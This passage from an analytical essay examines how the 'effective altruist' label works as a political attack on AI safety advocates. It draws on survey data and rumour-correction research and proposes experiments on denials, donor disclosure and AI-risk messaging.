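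The fall after 2022 may partly reflect how answers were scored, because Rethink Priorities suspected that its first estimate was still too high. Either way, the scandal did not make the movement widely known.

In the 2025 survey, 20 percent of people said they had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried and 16 percent said they had heard of FTX, though nobody checked those claims. About as many people said they recognised William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, as said they recognised an invented person. Bankman-Fried's greater recognition is probably why the mailer against Alex Bores mentioned "Bankman-Fried's buddies". His name may be losing its effect, since his recognition had fallen by two points in a few months.

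People who know the movement mostly like it. In 2025, between 65 and 70 percent had a positive view of it and between 20 and 28 percent a negative one. The year before, those who passed the strict check split 51 to 38. Neither result is precise, because 1 percent of 5,600 is only 56 people, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. People who had also heard of FTX rated the movement about a point lower than those who had not (4.4 against 5.6 among those who passed the strict check). This fits the view that the fraud hurt the movement's reputation, but people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways too.

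The researchers also gave people who had never heard of the movement a short description of it as a community that uses reasoning and evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. The description listed artificial intelligence last among the movement's causes. Fifty-seven percent reacted positively, 36 percent were neutral and 7 percent reacted negatively. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats reacted positively, compared with 50 percent of Republicans. Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, with the largest drop among Republicans. This decline came well before the Defense Department first attacked the movement by name.

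This is the only direct evidence for the strategy of Zachary Robinson and others who defend the name, and it is encouraging for them. But Rethink Priorities wrote a friendly description. An opponent would mention shrimp welfare and Sam Bankman-Fried, and most people's opinion may depend on which description they hear first.

Nobody appears to have published a 2026 poll that asks Americans about effective altruism by name, so the September campaign's effect on public recognition of the movement is unknown. In November, an AFP article carried by Khaleej Times described the movement as "once little known outside the tech world and some academic and political circles." That is a reporter's impression of the press coverage, and the coverage may have reached few of the people who don't follow politics.

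People can dislike a label that they cannot define. In July 2026 Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,248 adults about democratic socialism, according to The Straits Times' *Democratic socialism is poorly understood as Michigan contest looms, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Forty-seven percent said they did not understand its policies, but only 20 percent were unsure whether its ideas were good, so at least a quarter of respondents must have judged the ideas without claiming to understand them. Fifty-one percent saw few good ideas or none. Comparing the two labels overstates how well "effective altruist" works as an insult, though, because "socialism" has had bad associations in American politics for generations, while "effective" and "altruism" both sound like compliments.

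### Why legislators and reporters may react to it

Rethink Priorities found that recognition of the name "effective altruism" rose with education and income, peaked between the ages of 25 and 45, and was two to three times as high among men as among women. People who had attended certain elite universities knew the name more often than other graduates. Many congressional aides, policy researchers and political reporters would fit much of that description, so the label probably means far more to them than to the voters they work for or write about.

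An aide choosing among dozens of groups that want a meeting can use the "effective altruist" label as a quick reason to turn one down. A reporter can use it to turn a dull bill into a story about a network of rich donors. A legislator may worry about a future ad that uses the label, even if voters don't know the term today, because a picture of Bankman-Fried would explain it in a few seconds.

Officials sometimes give way to a charge that they know to be false. In the summer of 2009, opponents of President Obama's health care plan claimed that "death panels" would decide whether old and disabled people deserved treatment. In early 2011, with the law already in force, the administration withdrew Medicare funding for end-of-life counselling. The political scientist Adam Berinsky, in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), thinks that the rumour may have contributed at least indirectly to that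 decision. The administration could see that the counselling would keep the story alive, even though the claim was false.

But 86 percent of the public had heard that rumour within a week of Sarah Palin's post about it. Only one voter in a hundred can explain "effective altruism", so legislators have less to fear from the label. Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 while critics were tying it to effective altruists. No published experiment seems to have measured how officials react to the label. A researcher could send many offices the same briefing on an AI bill, mention effective altruist funding in half of the copies, and count the replies.

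### Denying a charge

Berinsky used the rumor about death panels to test denials. In May 2010 he recruited 1,701 people from a national sample and randomly assigned them to read different news stories, according to *How to Handle Rumors*, a brief from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics. One group read only quotations warning about the panels. Another also read a rebuttal with facts from the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans, and a third read a rebuttal from a Republican. A week later he questioned 699 of the more attentive respondents again.

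Berinsky measured how many people firmly rejected the rumour, and he counted "not sure" as a failure. That is a sensible measure for a political attack, which can succeed by leaving people in doubt. By this measure a denial was risky. In an earlier summary of the research, which Caltech posted, he reported that mentioning death panels made people less certain that the panels did not exist, even when the story immediately discredited the rumour. The doubt then lowered support for the health care law.

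His explanation is that people judge a claim partly by how easily it comes to mind, and repetition makes this easier. In a second experiment he asked some people to repeat the rumour to themselves, without suggesting that it was true, and they became less likely to reject it. The effect lasted for weeks. He also cites an experiment with a government flyer on flu vaccines that listed myths beside facts. People who took a test immediately after reading it made hardly any mistakes. Those who took it half an hour later tended to remember myths as facts, and fewer of them intended to get the vaccine.

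But Berinsky himself cites a review of 22 earlier studies on rumours in which the most common recommendation was to rebut them. Later experiments have more often found corrections helpful than harmful. So a denial probably does not usually make things worse, but it makes the charge more familiar, and the correction may fade sooner than the charge.

Berinsky's research applies most directly to denials of a specific charge, such as RAND's about Jason Matheny and President Biden's executive order, because he deliberately chose a rumour that undisputed facts could disprove. His respondents had heard about death panels for months, so he expected smaller effects than a new story would produce. Most voters would be hearing of effective altruism for the first time, so an attack or a clumsy denial might move them more.

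A denial also spreads a charge by making the news. Kapferer notes in *Denials* that the press is virtually obliged to print a high official's denial. The same probably holds for the head of a famous company, and in October 2026 AFP opened its explainer on effective altruism with Dario Amodei's denial.

### Hints and leading questions

Many attacks on AI safety advocates, including most of the September memo about effective altruism, never state a charge that anyone could deny. According to Kapferer's review of the research, innuendo persuades people less than a direct accusation but still leaves a bad impression, even when the source has little credibility. The review also reports that a rumour can affect people who do not believe it.

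If that is right, it weakens one of the answers advocates have tried. Bores spent much of his campaign pointing out who was paying for the advertisements against him, and defenders of effective altruism often note that its critics invest in AI companies. Listeners may accept both points and still remember the hint about Bankman-Fried. But Kapferer was summarising other people's studies, and a voter who already hates the donor may react more strongly than people in a psychology experiment did.

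Questions can have the same effect as hints. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) argues that listeners assume people ask questions for a reason. When an interviewer asks, "How much of your policy comes from effective altruism?", the audience infers that the interviewer has evidence that some of it does. A guest who tries to cooperate by replying "only a small part" can make this worse, because the reply accepts the premise even if the true answer is none. The television advertisement that phrased its attack on Bores as a question used this technique without giving him a chance to reply.

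An advocate in an interview can avoid some of this by describing their full relationship with effective altruism before answering the question. Listeners then have less reason to wonder what the interviewer knows. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving did this when he volunteered that his organisation funds much of the movement. Nobody has tested whether the approach works for the "effective altruist" label.

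Researchers could borrow a design from Nyhan and Reifler (2021), who invented an Alaska state senator named Don Swensen. Because Swensen was fictional, no participant already had an opinion of him. Each participant read one of four versions of a series of short news dispatches that hinted at misconduct by Swensen. The versions differed in the number and content of the dispatches. The researchers first asked participants how corrupt they thought the government was, then used the answers to spread cynical and trusting people evenly across the versions. Otherwise one version might have looked more damaging only because more cynics had read it.

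An experiment on the effective altruist label could use dispatches about an invented AI safety group that takes the movement's money. One version would contain only the accusation, and another would add Daniela Amodei's remark to Wired that she was no expert on the movement. Other versions could add a franker reply that admits some overlap, or a personal reason for worrying about AI, like Dario Amodei's account of his father's death. Half of the participants could then read an article about the group's actual ties to the movement. If participants responded well to the vague denial at first but badly after reading the article, that would help settle the argument over whether Anthropic's answers were prudent.

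### Allies whom nobody expected

Berinsky's more hopeful finding was that both Democrats and Republicans became more likely to reject the death panel story when a Republican politician rejected it. In a later summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), he wrote that rebuttals may work when they come from politicians who speak against their own interests.

Such a statement is informative because it is rare. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an accusation against an AI group is true. A friendly senator would almost always defend the group, perhaps 90 percent of the time if the accusation were true and 99 percent if it were false, so that defence should lower the voter's estimate only to about 48 percent. A hostile senator might defend the group 5 percent of the time if the accusation were true and 30 percent if it were false, so that defence should lower the estimate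 to about 14 percent. These figures are invented, but any reasonable numbers would show a gap between the two senators.

Berinsky also argued that neutral experts are less credible in a partisan dispute than people assume. This casts doubt on how persuasive Open Philanthropy's answer to David Sacks was, since it relied on the word "nonpartisan". It also suggests that Fei-Fei Li helped SB 53 more as a former opponent of SB 1047 than as one of the governor's impartial experts.

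The AI debate has produced several surprising endorsements, but none quite like the one in Berinsky's experiment, in which a Republican rejected the rumour itself. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Dario Amodei in September 2026, they endorsed his proposal but did not address whether he was an effective altruist. Their support gave people a reason to ignore the label without showing that it was wrong. The closest parallel to Berinsky's Republican may be Jordan Schachtel, who started the attack on Humans First and later granted that much conservative scepticism about AI was "entirely genuine".

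Humans First has a harder problem. Its leader is a Trump organiser, and her warnings about AI are surprising only while listeners think she reached her view by herself. Once they learn that the Center for AI Safety set up the group and looked for a conservative to lead it, they can attribute her warnings to her job. Steve Bannon's doubts about AI don't have this weakness because they predate the group.

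A result from 2010 may not hold for Republicans in 2026. A Republican senator who contradicts Trump on AI may convince Democrats but lose Republicans' support, because Republicans could decide the senator has changed sides.

### Naming donors

The polling on donors is clearer than the evidence on how disclosure changes votes. In the October 2026 poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, even about three in five Republicans said that backing from the AI industry's super PACs would put them off a candidate, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. But the pollsters named the donors in the question and asked people to predict their own behaviour. Voters who see an advertisement get a committee's name in small print and rarely look further.

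An experiment could show everyone the same advertisement for an AI safety bill and vary only what they learn about its funding. One group would see just the committee's name, a second would also see its largest donors, and a third would read that the donors were secret. Comparing the last two groups would show whether Public First Action gains or loses by keeping its donors' names private. The result would depend partly on who the donors were, so the researchers would have to test several lists.

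Rethink Priorities' survey suggests how the public would react to donor lists. Only 4 percent of adults claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy, the effective altruism movement's main funder, and 6 percent of GiveWell, against 59 percent for the Gates Foundation and 62 percent for OpenAI. Few voters would react to seeing Open Philanthropy on a list of donors, and probably fewer still now that it has a new name, but they would react to an AI company. A group that takes the movement's money would therefore probably lose little public support by publishing its donors. The harm would come from reporters and opponents, who know what the name means and tend to find out about the funding anyway.

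### Extinction, hacking and the word "safety"

Advocates who shift from extinction to nearer dangers are raising concerns that more people already share. In an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Majorities in both parties rated each of these risks as high. Only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction (40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans).

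The wording accounts for some of this, because it is easier to agree that something could happen eventually than to call the risk high. In the poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, at least 60 percent in each state agreed that AI "could eventually pose a risk" to humanity's survival, including a majority of Republicans. The charge that effective altruists hold odd beliefs may therefore still persuade a Republican legislator, who can point to the 24 percent.

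*AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that between 82 and 86 percent agreed with statements presented without arguments, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch." Support ranged from 55 to 70 percent for six proposals presented with arguments from both sides. These were different proposals, so the objections alone may not explain the gap. But when an advocate tells a senator that 86 percent of voters want an off switch, that figure comes from a question that included no opposing arguments.

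"Security" may be a more useful word than "safety". Seventy percent supported making AI companies protect their systems from foreign governments, while 59 percent supported government safety testing before release. The difference was largest among independents, at 74 against 56 percent. But the policies themselves also differ, since one guards against foreign theft and the other gives the federal government a say over American products. A clean test would use both words for the same policy.

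The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want measures for the safe deployment of AI and reject both an outright ban and a complete lack of rules. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. When voters had to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the safety measures. Irreplaceable, which asks for a freeze, and the sponsors of SB 53, who settled for disclosure, could both find support in the same survey.

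A message's popularity is a poor guide to how many people it will win over, because nearly everyone may already accept a popular argument, while a less familiar one may change more minds. The "effective altruist" label could also hurt some messages more than others. Suppose a warning about extinction raises support for a bill by 6 points, but calling the bill's sponsors effective altruists takes away 5. Suppose a warning about children raises support by only 4 points, but the label takes away none. The extinction message would do better in a test without the attack but worse in a campaign where opponents used it. To measure the label's effect, researchers would have to test each message with and without the attack, then repeat the test with legislative staff.
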